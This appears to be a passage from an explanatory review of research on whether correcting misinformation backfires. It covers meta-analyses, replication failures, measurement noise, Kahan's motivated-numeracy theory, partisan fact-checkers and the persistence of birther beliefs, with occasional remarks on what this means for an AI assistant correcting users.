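Some of the best remaining evidence for the backfire effect came from a 2017 study of 120 people, in which Pluviano and colleagues reported that a list of vaccine myths and facts increased false beliefs a week later. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the experiment with the same materials and 380 people in Britain. They also tested a list of ten myths, labelled as myths, with no facts to replace them. Neither list increased false beliefs, immediately or after a week. The list with facts reduced them at first, but after a week the reduction was too small to confirm. Neither list backfired among parents or among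 the third of participants most hostile to vaccines.

Their figures also show why a few individual rises in concern don't prove that a correction backfired. In the control group, which read about avoiding medical errors, 20% of people expressed more concern about vaccines immediately afterwards than they had at the start, compared with only 5% of those who read the myths and facts. People's answers shift when they are simply asked again. This problem of test–retest reliability matters a great deal for the studies that still report backfire.

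Repetition may do harm in one circumstance, when someone denies a claim that nobody had made and readers have reason to distrust the denial. Ecker and other psychologists ran three more experiments, published in 2023, with 1,156 people who read invented news reports. Some of the reports denied a cause that nobody had suggested. For example, a football team's chairman said that the star player's absence was not due to a failed drug test. Such denials did not backfire in the first two experiments, even after a week. In the third, the psychologists included some denials that readers had reason to distrust, and these led people to mention the denied cause more often when they answered in their own words. The effect did not appear on rating scales, so it is far from certain. An assistant would run this risk mainly by denying a rumour that the user had never brought up.

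### How much corrections change beliefs

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, estimate the usual size of the effect. They express it as *d*, the difference between the corrected and uncorrected groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people and found large effects, with *d* between 1.14 and 1.33. *Fact-Checking* (Walter and colleagues, 2020), which covered only political claims, pooled 30 studies with 20,963 people and found a *d* of 0.29. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 3 points, the effect in *Fact-Checking* would be a drop of a little under one point, and the effects in *Debunking* would be drops of about three and a half to four.

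Much of the gap probably comes from the material. Many of the experiments in the first set used invented stories, like the warehouse fire, that participants had no prior attachment to. Walter and colleagues also found that existing beliefs and ideology weakened the effect of political fact-checks. The smaller figure is therefore the better guide to what an assistant could expect from one reply about a political claim, and it is still a shift toward more accurate beliefs.

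Nearly all of this work took place in rich English-speaking countries. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, using 22 real fact-checks. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs in every country, by at least 0.59 points on average on a five-point scale, and most effects were still measurable more than two weeks later.

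### Who and what the experiments leave out

Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, but Guess and Coppock found no backlash in their national sample either. The workers have also taken many surveys and may look for the answer the researcher wants, though Guess and Coppock cite several studies in which telling online participants what the researchers expected made little difference.

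The setting is a more serious limit. Participants read a short text that researchers gave them, from a source they had no history with, and then answered questions alone. Outside an experiment, they could have scrolled past it. Nobody argued with them or made them feel foolish in front of others. Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence might drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other, but leave the question open. The follow-ups were also short, mostly between one and three weeks.

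These samples also include few committed believers. The most vaccine-hostile third of the British participants was about 127 people, or roughly 25 for each of the five kinds of material. Groups that small can reveal a large backfire but not a slight one. People who have spent years campaigning against vaccines would be rare even in that third, so we could learn almost nothing from its average about how they react to being corrected.

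## Why do some studies still report backfire?

Studies that report backfire often count how many people moved in the wrong direction after a correction. Some people move that way without a correction, as the control group in the British vaccine experiment showed.

### How random error can look like backfire

The quiz-maker might rate the Kenya claim at 7 on Monday and 8 on Thursday without having changed her mind. She may never have had an exact number in her head, or she may have read the question less carefully the second time. Test–retest reliability is how closely people's answers agree when they answer the same question twice and nothing has changed in between. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 1 if the second answers line up perfectly with the first and 0 if the two are unrelated.

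Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by exactly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, so that it backfires on nobody. Each answer also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which puts about two-thirds of answers within 1.5 points of what the person really believes. A researcher who asks before and after the correction will see:

Observed change = −1 + error in the second answer − error in the first answer

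The two errors together have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12 points. Someone appears to have moved the wrong way whenever the errors push the change up by more than 1 point, which is 0.47 standard deviations (1 ÷ 2.12). If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens to about 32% of people.

| Standard deviation of the error in each answer | Apparent backfire after the correction | Apparent rise with no correction |
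|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 32% | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 8% | 50% |

The calculation allows fractional answers. If people had to choose whole numbers, many would give the same answer twice and all these percentages would be lower. Either way, a wrong-way rate of 32% can occur even when the correction helped everyone, so it means little without the rate among similar people who saw no correction. The same is true of any wrong-way rate, including the 19.3% from a study of detail and confidence in corrections. Averages are more reliable because the errors cancel in a large group, so the average falls by the full point.

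Noise distorts results more when researchers group people by their first answer. Someone whose real belief is about 4 may happen to answer 2, and her next answer will probably be higher. Low first answers therefore tend to be followed by higher ones, and high first answers by lower ones, even if nobody's belief changes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues simulate it for two questions, one with a reliability of .40 and one with .85. They lower every second answer by 2.5 points, as if a correction had worked on everyone. More of the people who started low still finish above their first answer on the less reliable question than on the more reliable one.

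### What happens without a correction

Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured both rates in their 2022 experiments, which included the Marmite claim. They asked 388 Americans in the first experiment and 532 in the second to rate 21 false claims mixed with 21 true ones. Right after rating each claim, about half the participants learned whether it was true and read a short explanation. The other half, the retest group, only rated the claims. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again. In theory, a delay makes both worldview and familiarity backfire more likely.

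Swire-Thompson and colleagues counted only rises of two points or more, because someone who hovers around 7.5 might say 7 once and 8 the next time. On the average claim in the first experiment, 13% of corrected people showed a rise that large, compared with 24% of the retest group. In the second, the figures were 14% and 25%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the second pair, but the statistical test beside it shows the right order.) The imaginary people with an error of 1.5 points, answering in whole numbers, would show almost the same rates: about 12% with the correction and 24% without. The match is partly luck, since the real claims differed a good deal, but it shows that ordinary noise can produce figures like these.

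In the second experiment, the share of corrected people whose belief rose ranged from 3% to 34% across claims. But belief did not rise significantly more often among corrected people than in the retest group for any claim in either experiment.

The retest group is an imperfect baseline because rating a claim means reading it, and the group's average belief in the false claims rose slightly over the three weeks, as the illusory truth effect would predict. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared corrected people's final ratings with the retest group's first ratings, and corrected people still believed the false claims much less. The only exception was the Marmite claim in the second experiment, and that result was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the number of claims tested. They also recruited the first experiment's two groups at different times instead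 of assigning people at random, but the second experiment used random assignment and gave the same results.

Backfire rates were highest on the claims that people rated least consistently. Swire-Thompson and colleagues calculated each claim's reliability from the retest groups. Reliability correlated with the backfire rate among corrected people at −.61 in the first experiment and −.73 in the second, so it accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation in backfire rates between claims.

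If worldview backfire were responsible, the rates should have been highest for claims that people found important or believed strongly. Importance made no detectable difference. Strength of belief made none in the first experiment, and in the second the rates were highest for the claims people believed least, as regression to the mean would produce. The results fit familiarity backfire slightly better, because unfamiliar claims had higher rates. But people also rate unfamiliar claims less reliably, and once the analysis accounted for reliability, unfamiliarity explained nothing more in the first experiment and only about 7% of the differences in the second. With just 21 claims, the effects of unfamiliarity and unreliable ratings are hard to separate.

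Some of the inconsistency may come from the beliefs themselves. An American who has never thought about what goes into Marmite has no settled view, and may answer 3 this month and 6 the next without coming to believe anything more strongly.

### Single questions and small groups

The 2020 review covered 72 measures of belief or behaviour from 31 studies. About half used a single question, and these produced 81% of the reported backfires. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found a backfire on 37% of the single-question measures (13 of 35) and 8% of the others (3 of 37).

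Asking several questions helps because accidental high and low answers tend to cancel out. If each of nine questions has an independent error of 1.5 points, their average has an error of only 0.5 (1.5 ÷ √9), which would cut the apparent backfire in the earlier example from 32% to 8%. The count alone can't show that single questions cause false alarms, because the studies also differed in other ways. But the backfire in the 2017 vaccine study disappeared when Ecker and colleagues used sets of questions and a larger sample.

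Small groups also make averages noisy. Suppose a correction lowers belief by 1 point among people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 3. With 15 corrected people and 15 uncorrected, the corrected group will still have the higher average belief in about 18% of experiments. With 500 in each group, this will practically never happen. A difference between groups of 15 must also exceed 2 points to be statistically significant, so any backfire that passes the test will look large. The first Iraq experiment, with 33 conservatives, was about this size.

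Most groups this small are subgroups, and the review shows that these differ from study to study. Besides the vaccine-wary groups that Nyhan and Reifler studied, researchers have reported backfire among Republicans reading about climate change, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and attentive right-wing readers of an invented story about politicians misusing public money. They have also reported it among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, reading about the "death panels" that American health reform would supposedly create. Defenders of worldview backfire can explain this variation by saying that different topics threaten different people, which may be true, but this explanation makes the theory very hard to refute unless researchers name the group in advance.

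### The tendency to agree

Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Researchers can measure this tendency by showing some people a claim, such as "Obama was born in Kenya", and others its denial. If more people accept the claim than reject the denial, part of the apparent belief comes from that tendency. The gap tends to be larger on survey platforms with many careless or dishonest respondents.

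The habit of agreeing with everything raises apparent belief with or without a correction, so it shouldn't create a difference between two large random groups. It can create one between small groups, because one group may happen to contain more people with the habit. Careless people also answer questions about themselves carelessly, which puts some of them in the wrong subgroup. Imagine a survey of 1,000 people in which 20 are truly at the far right of a seven-point political scale and 50 tick boxes at random. About 7 of the 50 will also land at the far right, where they will make up about a quarter of the subgroup. Asking people to choose between two opposing statements, rather than whether they agree with one, avoids the problem of habitual agreement but doesn't make anyone pay attention.

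### Fact-checks for different audiences

*When Truth Misleads* (Müller and Holzinger, 2026), an Austrian study, reports that a conventional fact-check moved people away from the truth in 39.3% of cases, compared with 13.6% for an alternative designed to suit people with different levels of trust in institutions. The alternative described how a claim would be judged from three perspectives. For the claim that 5G damages health, the perspectives were physics, medical research and critics of official health advice. Everyone in the alternative group read the same text, rather than one tailored to them.

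The study's control group wrote down reasons for and against each claim without any outside information, and 25.9% of its ratings moved away from the truth. The fact-check's 39% is therefore about 13 points above the control rate. The study had 45 students, only five of them in the low-trust category, and the percentages represent 22 of 56 ratings, 6 of 44 and 15 of 58. The average changes in the three groups did not differ significantly.

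The scoring has a bigger problem. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 10, where a positive change is supposed to mean movement towards the truth.

| Claim | Fact-check | Three perspectives | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G causes significant health damage | +1.00 | −0.12 | +0.32 |
| City trees significantly reduce local air pollution | −0.68 | +0.25 | −0.53 |
| Vaccines alter human genetic material | −1.42 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

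The results section treats the vaccine claim as true, so a lower rating counts as movement away from the truth. But the appendix words the claim as it is worded here and lists it as false. If the students saw that wording, the −1.42 is a successful correction recorded with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign changes the overall average for the fact-check from −0.39 to +0.57, the best of the three groups, compared with +0.09 for the three perspectives and zero for the control. A sign error would also explain why the fact-check seemed to do the most harm among students who trusted institutions, since they were the most likely to believe its information about vaccines.

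The claim about trees is true only with heavy qualifications. The fact-check told students that the effect is small and depends on the street, so a student who then gave a lower rating to a claim that says "significantly reduce" had understood the fact-check. That leaves 5G as the only claim whose scoring is straightforward, and the conventional fact-check did best on that claim.

### Chatbots that argue from values

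*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion rather than correction. Its chatbots argued for raising or cutting American defence spending, with appeals to fiscal responsibility, and participants gave their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after the chat. A preference isn't a factual belief, so a change in it can't be a backfire as defined here. The study could still show whether an argument against people's values moves their preferences in the opposite direction.

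A third chatbot stayed neutral, for comparison. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 wanted more spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, but so did 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. Among liberals, 7 of 62 wanted less spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for more, compared with 9 of 68 after talking to the neutral one. At least one apparent reversal was probably a mistake. Wise and colleagues describe a moderate who agreed with the case for cuts and then chose a higher number, apparently by misreading the scale.

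Wise and colleagues also report backfire in 32 of the 62 liberals, but their table lists those 32 as having made no change, which is resistance rather than backfire. One of the 32 argued heatedly with the chatbot and then wrote "my choice hasn't changed at all". The researchers classed this as backfire because the participant's reasons had become more elaborate.

The design could have hidden some real reversals, because liberals who had already chosen the lowest level of spending could not go lower. The analysis also included only 336 of the 514 people recruited, because the others lost their connection, sent fewer than the required six messages or left the survey unfinished. If people were more likely to drop out when they disagreed with their chatbot, the remaining groups are not strictly comparable.

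### Where backfire could still occur

A few people may really believe a false claim more strongly after someone corrects them. Suppose a correction raises belief by 2 points in 2% of people and lowers it by 1 point in everyone else. The average falls by 0.94 points instead of 1, and hardly any experiment could detect the difference. To find such people, researchers would have to measure the same individuals reliably several times before and after corrections, and check that belief kept rising in the same ones. An assistant has much less evidence if the quiz-maker replies that she is now surer than ever about Kenya, because it has only one answer, given in the middle of an argument.

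Backfire may also occur in groups with extreme views. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* cites a study in which strong supporters of free markets became less accepting of climate change after learning that scientists agree about it. This subgroup result needs the same checks as the others, but the large experiments don't directly contradict it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek out committed conspiracy believers, such as followers of QAnon, and they point out that most studies reporting backfire didn't either.

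Odd corrections may also backfire. Autry and Duarte found backfire among undergraduates given strangely worded denials of something nobody had said. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests that the strangeness caused the backfire, because people expect a speaker to have a reason for denying something. Its experiments did not vary how strange the denials were, so this explanation remains a guess.

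The 2022 experiments also did not measure how threatening a correction felt or how closely a claim was tied to someone's identity. For *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) chose claims that should have touched on people's identities and made corrections feel threatening. Their 680 participants in the United States, France and South Africa read real posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, some about transgender athletes, security threats and health rules, and judged claims again after the Games. Wack and colleagues had predicted a small backfire but found no evidence of one (*d* = 0.048). Results varied somewhat between claims, and people who had seen the fact-checks became slightly more likely to think that others believed the false claims (*d* = 0.125). The experiment did not settle whether the source of a fact-check matters,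 and some research suggests that fact-checks by political opponents are more likely to backfire.

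## Does political identity stop people from accepting facts?

Corrections seldom backfire, but political loyalty could still keep people from accepting them. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, offers the best-known explanation of how this might happen. He starts from the observation that most people suffer little from being wrong about politics.

### Why a false belief can be the cheaper one

Suppose a mechanic owns a garage in a town where most people think climate change is a hoax. His opinion has practically no effect on the climate. To use invented numbers, if his votes and conversations have a one in 100 million chance of changing national policy, and the right policy would be worth $100,000 to him, being right about the climate is worth a tenth of a cent to him. But if he disagrees openly with his neighbours, he could lose customers and friends.

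*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) builds a theory on this imbalance. People depend on groups that share their values, and on a few questions of fact the group's answer has become a sign of loyalty. On those questions, people have a strong reason to read the evidence in a way that agrees with their group, and almost no personal reason to read it accurately. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, meaning motivated reasoning to keep one's beliefs in line with the group's. He considers it rational for the individual because it serves a real interest. It does harm when everyone does it, because the country then takes longer to agree on facts that affect everyone.

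Kahan and colleagues think that very few facts become signs of loyalty to a group. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections, for example, and on questions like that most people come to believe what the best evidence supports. So the theory applies to issues like climate change and gun control, but not to most factual questions.

Kahan predicts that people who reason well will disagree about such issues more than others do, because they are better at finding evidence for their group's position. The main rival explanation is that people disagree because they don't understand the science, in which case people who reason well should disagree less.

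His theory predicts resistance but doesn't require backfire. The mechanic keeps his standing as long as he doesn't change his mind, and he gains little by becoming even surer. The large experiments that failed to find backfire therefore don't refute the theory. They do suggest that identity-protective cognition has limits, since most partisans in them moved towards the facts.

Kahan's argument also has a gap, because the mechanic's neighbours can punish him only for what he says or does. He could accept the science and keep quiet about it. To explain sincere false beliefs, Kahan has to assume that people find it hard to believe one thing and say another. If that assumption is wrong, a private conversation with an AI assistant should be one of the easier places to accept an unwelcome fact.

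### One table of numbers, two stories

Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic tested both explanations in spring 2013 on 1,111 American adults. They used word problems to measure each person's numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then looked at the results of one invented study and said what they showed. In one version, the study was a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

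| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

According to this trial, people are better off without the cream. Of the 298 people who used it, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who didn't. The raw counts make the cream seem to work, because far more of its users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and far more people got better with it than without it (223 against 107). Those counts are misleading because more than twice as many people used the cream as didn't.

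Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer was sometimes that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban and sometimes that it was more likely to rise. In every version, the answer that seemed obvious was wrong.

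Across all versions, 59% of people got the problem wrong. On the skin cream version, more numerate people did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. Three-quarters of the most numerate tenth answered that version correctly, compared with 57% on the gun ban version. The next table uses the researchers' statistical model to show how much better people who solved seven of the numeracy problems did on the gun ban version than people who solved three. The figures are percentage-point differences in the chance of a correct answer, with 95% margins of error.

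| Participants | Correct answer suited their politics | Correct answer went against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | +21 (±16) | +3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | +32 (±20) | +11 (±20) |

High numeracy clearly helped only when the correct answer was welcome. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people looked harder at the numbers when they disliked what they first saw. Suppose a liberal glances at the table and thinks it shows that gun bans increase crime. She dislikes that answer, so she looks again, and if she is good with numbers she finds her mistake. A liberal whose first glance suggests that bans reduce crime has no reason to look again, however good she is with numbers.

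People were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, by 25 points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. That 20-point difference is the evidence that numerical skill makes polarisation worse. Its margin of error is 16 points, so the real difference could be as small as 4.

The experiment also found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the numbers showed crime rising under a ban than when they showed it falling. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to fail. If they are right, people's existing beliefs affected their answers even where party loyalty did not.

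Kahan had reported a similar pattern in a 2012 survey on climate change. The survey compared people's scientific knowledge with how worried they already were about the climate, and didn't ask them to interpret new evidence. People with different cultural values differed in how worried they were, and the gap was widest among those who understood the most science. This fits Kahan's theory, but people who know a lot of science may also follow politics more closely and so know better what their own side thinks. A survey taken at one time can't easily separate these explanations.

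Neither study tested corrections. Participants in the numeracy experiment had to interpret the numbers themselves, whereas people who are corrected are given the answer. An assistant can do the division for the user and explain why 223 is misleading.

### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Other researchers have mostly not found that numerate people are more biased. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people's beliefs affected how they read the data, but that this effect was no stronger in people who were good with numbers. When participants had to consider competing interpretations before answering, the highly numerate were more likely than others to choose the correct one, even when it contradicted their beliefs.

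Kahan objected in an email, reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that calling the study a failed replication was misleading because it differed from his in the number of participants and in how widely they varied in numeracy and politics. The objection is reasonable for a small study of an effect that depends on comparing subgroups, but it is harder to make against later studies.

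Persson and colleagues committed to their method in advance and ran a much larger test, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). It had 3,000 participants and did not find that numeracy generally increased the effect of politics, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024).

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) report the most careful replication so far in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They tested 2,355 people from a panel chosen to represent the American population, after one of the original researchers had agreed it was representative enough. They used the numbers from the original study and covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

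People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped almost exactly as much when that answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, Kahan's original topic, the pattern was reversed. Politics made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and only 2 points among the rest, although this contrast could be due to chance. Only taxes showed a pattern like Kahan's, and that result could also be due to chance.

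Stagnaro and colleagues also count ten earlier replication attempts by independent teams. One, in Australia, found the original effect, and six did not. They class the other three, including the one by Persson and colleagues, as mixed. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), an early version of one of the six that was later published in a journal, describes a test in which 746 Western Europeans read about immigration. It reproduced part of Kahan's result, but highly numerate people were no more polarised than anyone else. A more recent study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, found that people judged invented studies partly by whether they agreed with the findings. It found no significant sign that numeracy strengthened this bias, though its data were too weak to rule that out.

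Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers and showed some of them the numbers as shaded lines instead of a table. Accuracy rose from 43% with the table to 56% with the lines, and the lines helped about as much on the skin cream question as on the gun ban question. Much of the difficulty therefore has nothing to do with politics. Numeracy again did not increase the effect of political outlook.

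Together, these studies support part of Kahan's theory. Political loyalty, or something closely related to it, makes people somewhat worse at reading unwelcome data. The studies offer much less support for the idea that clever people are the most biased, so an assistant has no good reason to expect a well-educated user to be especially resistant to correction.

### Loyalty or prior belief?

Even a 9-point effect doesn't prove that people are protecting their standing, because conservatives and liberals usually already believe different things, as well as having different loyalties. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people who reason well may rely more on what they already believe, which could produce Kahan's pattern without any wish to please a group. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath similarly argue that people who want to be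 accurate about climate change may still disagree about which sources to trust, and so draw different conclusions from the same report.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, shows how this can happen. Suppose a gun ban either reduces crime or increases it. Anna is 90% sure that it reduces crime, and Ben is 90% sure that it increases it. They read about a study that found that the ban increases crime. Before seeing the result, both gave the study a 50% chance of being sound. They agree that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time.

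Anna would have given a sound study only an 18% chance of producing this result, which is 0.9 × 0.1 (the ban works and the study is mistaken) plus 0.1 × 0.9 (the ban fails and the study is right). A flawed study would produce the same result half the time. Her estimate of the chance that the study is sound therefore falls from 50% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50), or 26%. Ben would have given a sound study an 82% chance of producing this result, so his estimate rises from 50% to 62%.

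| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ban reduces crime, before the study | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after seeing its result | 26% | 62% |
| Chance that the ban reduces crime, after the study | 79% | 5% |

Anna now thinks the study is probably flawed and Ben thinks it is probably sound, much as the Stanford students disagreed about the death penalty studies in 1979. Neither has a group to please. Both have moved towards the study's conclusion, as people did in Guess and Coppock's experiments. Anna still thinks the ban works, and an observer who saw only her final answer and her criticism of the study might mistake her for someone in denial.

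Kahan replies that Bayes' rule is a way to combine new evidence with existing beliefs, but it doesn't determine how much weight the evidence deserves. In his view, people who weigh evidence according to their group's position are engaged in motivated reasoning, even if they apply the rule correctly. He distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people weigh evidence according to what they already believe.

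The distinction is clear in principle, but it doesn't show that Anna has made a mistake. A surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong, just as a thermometer that reads 50°C in a cool room is probably broken. The distinction is also hard to test, because people tend to learn their beliefs about gun control from the same groups whose approval they might want. If an experiment reverses a study's result and people's opinion of the study reverses too, either their existing beliefs or a desire for approval could explain the change.

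Researchers can partly distinguish the effects of belief and loyalty by measuring them separately. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points. This suggests that loyalty matters in its own right, although a short survey question can't measure everything a person believes about a policy.

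Yu and Opfer found something closer to the critics' view, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Numerate people did better when the data agreed with their prior opinion, on both the skin cream and gun ban questions. Social pressure is unlikely to explain the skin cream result, since hardly anyone's friends care what they think of an invented skin cream. But numerate people also, oddly, did worse than others whenever the correct answer was a decrease. Careless participants who tended to tick the first option, which was the decrease on the gun question, could have produced that pattern. Stagnaro and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it comes from a better sample and a planned analysis.

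If the quiz-maker fears looking disloyal, more evidence about Obama's birth certificate may not help much, and the assistant would do better to avoid making his birthplace a test of which side she is on. If she trusts different sources, the assistant could cite one that she accepts. The assistant usually can't tell which cause applies, but it can address both in a sentence or two.

### Who delivers the correction

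If loyalty or trust matters, a correction from a political opponent should work less well than one from an ally. Diego Reinero, Elizabeth Harris, Steve Rathje, Annie Duke and Jay Van Bavel tested this in three experiments with 1,217 people. Benton (2023) describes the experiments in *When it comes to misinformation, partisanship overpowers fact-checking, over and over again*, an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab. Participants read a tweet containing misinformation, rated how much they believed it, read a tweet correcting it, and then rated the first tweet again. The tweets appeared to come from famous politicians, obscure ones, ordinary users or neutral organisations.

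On average, the corrections reduced belief by 3.7 points out of 100 in the experiment with famous politicians, 9.3 points with obscure ones and 5.9 points with ordinary users. Whether a claim came from the reader's own party affected belief about five times as much as the correction did. Duke writes in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that people remain very far apart even after they update their beliefs.

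In the best-known result, corrections from political opponents were 52% more likely to backfire, meaning that a person's second rating was higher than their first. This happened about a quarter of the time overall. Nieman Lab describes no uncorrected comparison group, so many of those increases may be noise.

Random error can make backfire look more common after corrections from opponents than from allies if opponents' corrections are merely weaker. Suppose a correction from an ally lowers everyone's belief by 8 points and one from an opponent lowers it by 4, and each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. Then about 24% of the people corrected by an ally will seem to move the wrong way, compared with 36% of those corrected by an opponent. Apparent backfire is about 50% more common with opponents, even though nobody's belief has risen. The 52% increase in the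 real data may have a different cause, but it doesn't show that corrections from opponents strengthen false beliefs.

The experiment with famous politicians also makes it hard to tell whether people were reacting to the person correcting them or defending the politician who had posted the false tweet. The correction always came from the party opposed to that politician, so when an opponent corrected the reader, the false claim had always come from the reader's own side.

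*Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, the 2025 experiment, did include a group that saw no warnings. Its 216 American participants, about half liberal and half conservative, rated the accuracy of real and false headlines from 1 to 7. The other participants saw warnings on the false headlines from either a "Blue Fact-Checker" or a "Red Fact-Checker". The researchers told the Blue group beforehand that its fact-checker leaned liberal and often called conservative politicians' statements false, and told the Red group the reverse about theirs. The warnings themselves were identical. The table shows the average ratings for false headlines.

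| False headline | No warning | Warning from own side | Warning from opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited the reader's politics | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Went against the reader's politics | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

When a false headline suited the reader's politics, a warning from a fact-checker on the other side worked nearly as well as one from the reader's own side, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. When the headline went against the reader's politics, only a warning from the opposing side's fact-checker had a statistically significant effect. Someone who calls a claim false even though it helps their own side may seem more believable. The paper cites one earlier study in which corrections from such unlikely sources worked better, but also another in which the source's party made little difference for most people.

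These results count against the idea that people automatically reject facts from the other side, but the test was fairly gentle. The fact-checkers were invented, so participants had no history of disliking them. The warning was already on the post when people first rated it, so nobody had to retract an earlier answer. Because the study reported averages for groups of 30 to 38 people of each political leaning, it could also have missed a small minority who reacted badly.

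An AI assistant is usually in a better position than either fact-checker because it belongs to no party and many users have no reason to see it as an opponent. Some users will still suspect it of taking sides, so researchers have also tested the effect of warning people that a chatbot is biased.

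## If corrections work, why do false beliefs last?

In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, about a decade after their government concluded that there were no significant stocks. Nyhan, who helped make the backfire effect famous, argued in 2021 that backfire doesn't explain why such beliefs last. In his account, the effects of corrections wear off, corrections seldom reach the people who need them, and politicians keep repeating the false claims.

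Nyhan also considers whether people mean what they tell pollsters, since some may give the answer that flatters their side. Researchers test this by paying for correct answers. On prominent political disputes, payment reduces false answers only modestly, so he concludes that most of these beliefs are sincere.

### The birth certificate

Obama released his long-form birth certificate on 27 April 2011. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tracked its effect in surveys by the polling firm YouGov (2012), which asked whether Obama was born in the United States. The last row comes from a later YouGov update.

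| Poll | True | False | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011, before release | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| April 2011, after release | 67% | 13% | 20% |
| January 2012 | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| July 2012 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| September 2012 | 59% | 21% | 19% |

The share answering "true" rose by 12 points but had fallen back to its starting level by July 2012. The September figure is slightly higher, but two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by four points by chance. Among Republicans, YouGov found a bigger initial jump, from 30% to 47%.

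Most of the early gain seems to have come from people who had been unsure. "Not sure" answers fell by 10 points, while "false" answers fell by only 2. The certificate may have persuaded few firm disbelievers, and people without a settled view may be the most likely to change their minds again.

By July, more people answered "false" than before the release. The polls can't show whether the release backfired, because they have no comparison group of Americans who never heard about the certificate, and a presidential campaign was under way. Without the certificate, the figure might have been even higher.

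In 2020, after Obama had left office, 34% of Americans and 56% of Republicans said it was probably or definitely true that he was born in Kenya, according to FiveThirtyEight's *The Birther Myth Stuck Around For Years* (2021). That question offered "probably true" as an answer, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2012. Nyhan told FiveThirtyEight that belief dipped when news coverage reminded people of the evidence, then usually returned to its earlier level.

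### What a correction leaves behind

Even at first, corrections often remove only part of a false claim's influence. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

The warehouse-fire experiment can measure this continued influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that participants answer ten questions about the fire. People who never read about the flammable liquids mention them in one answer on average, people who read about them without a correction mention them in six, and people who also read the correction mention them in three. The claim added five mentions and the correction removed three, so the continued influence is the remaining two. A common explanation is that the correction rules out the cause readers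 were given without supplying another, so they fall back on the only one they have.

In their *Debunking* meta-analysis, Chan and colleagues estimated the remaining influence at a *d* of 0.75 to 1.06, or roughly two to three points on a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 3. But many of those experiments used invented stories, and the influence can be much smaller for real claims. In their second experiment on obscure claims, Ecker and colleagues also asked people directly how much they believed each one.

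| What people saw | Rating at once | Rating after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Claim and correction | 1.92 | 3.82 |
| Difference | −1.96 | −1.24 |

People who saw neither the claims nor the corrections gave an average rating of 4.29. The corrected group's average was still below that after a week, so on this measure the claims had no continued influence.

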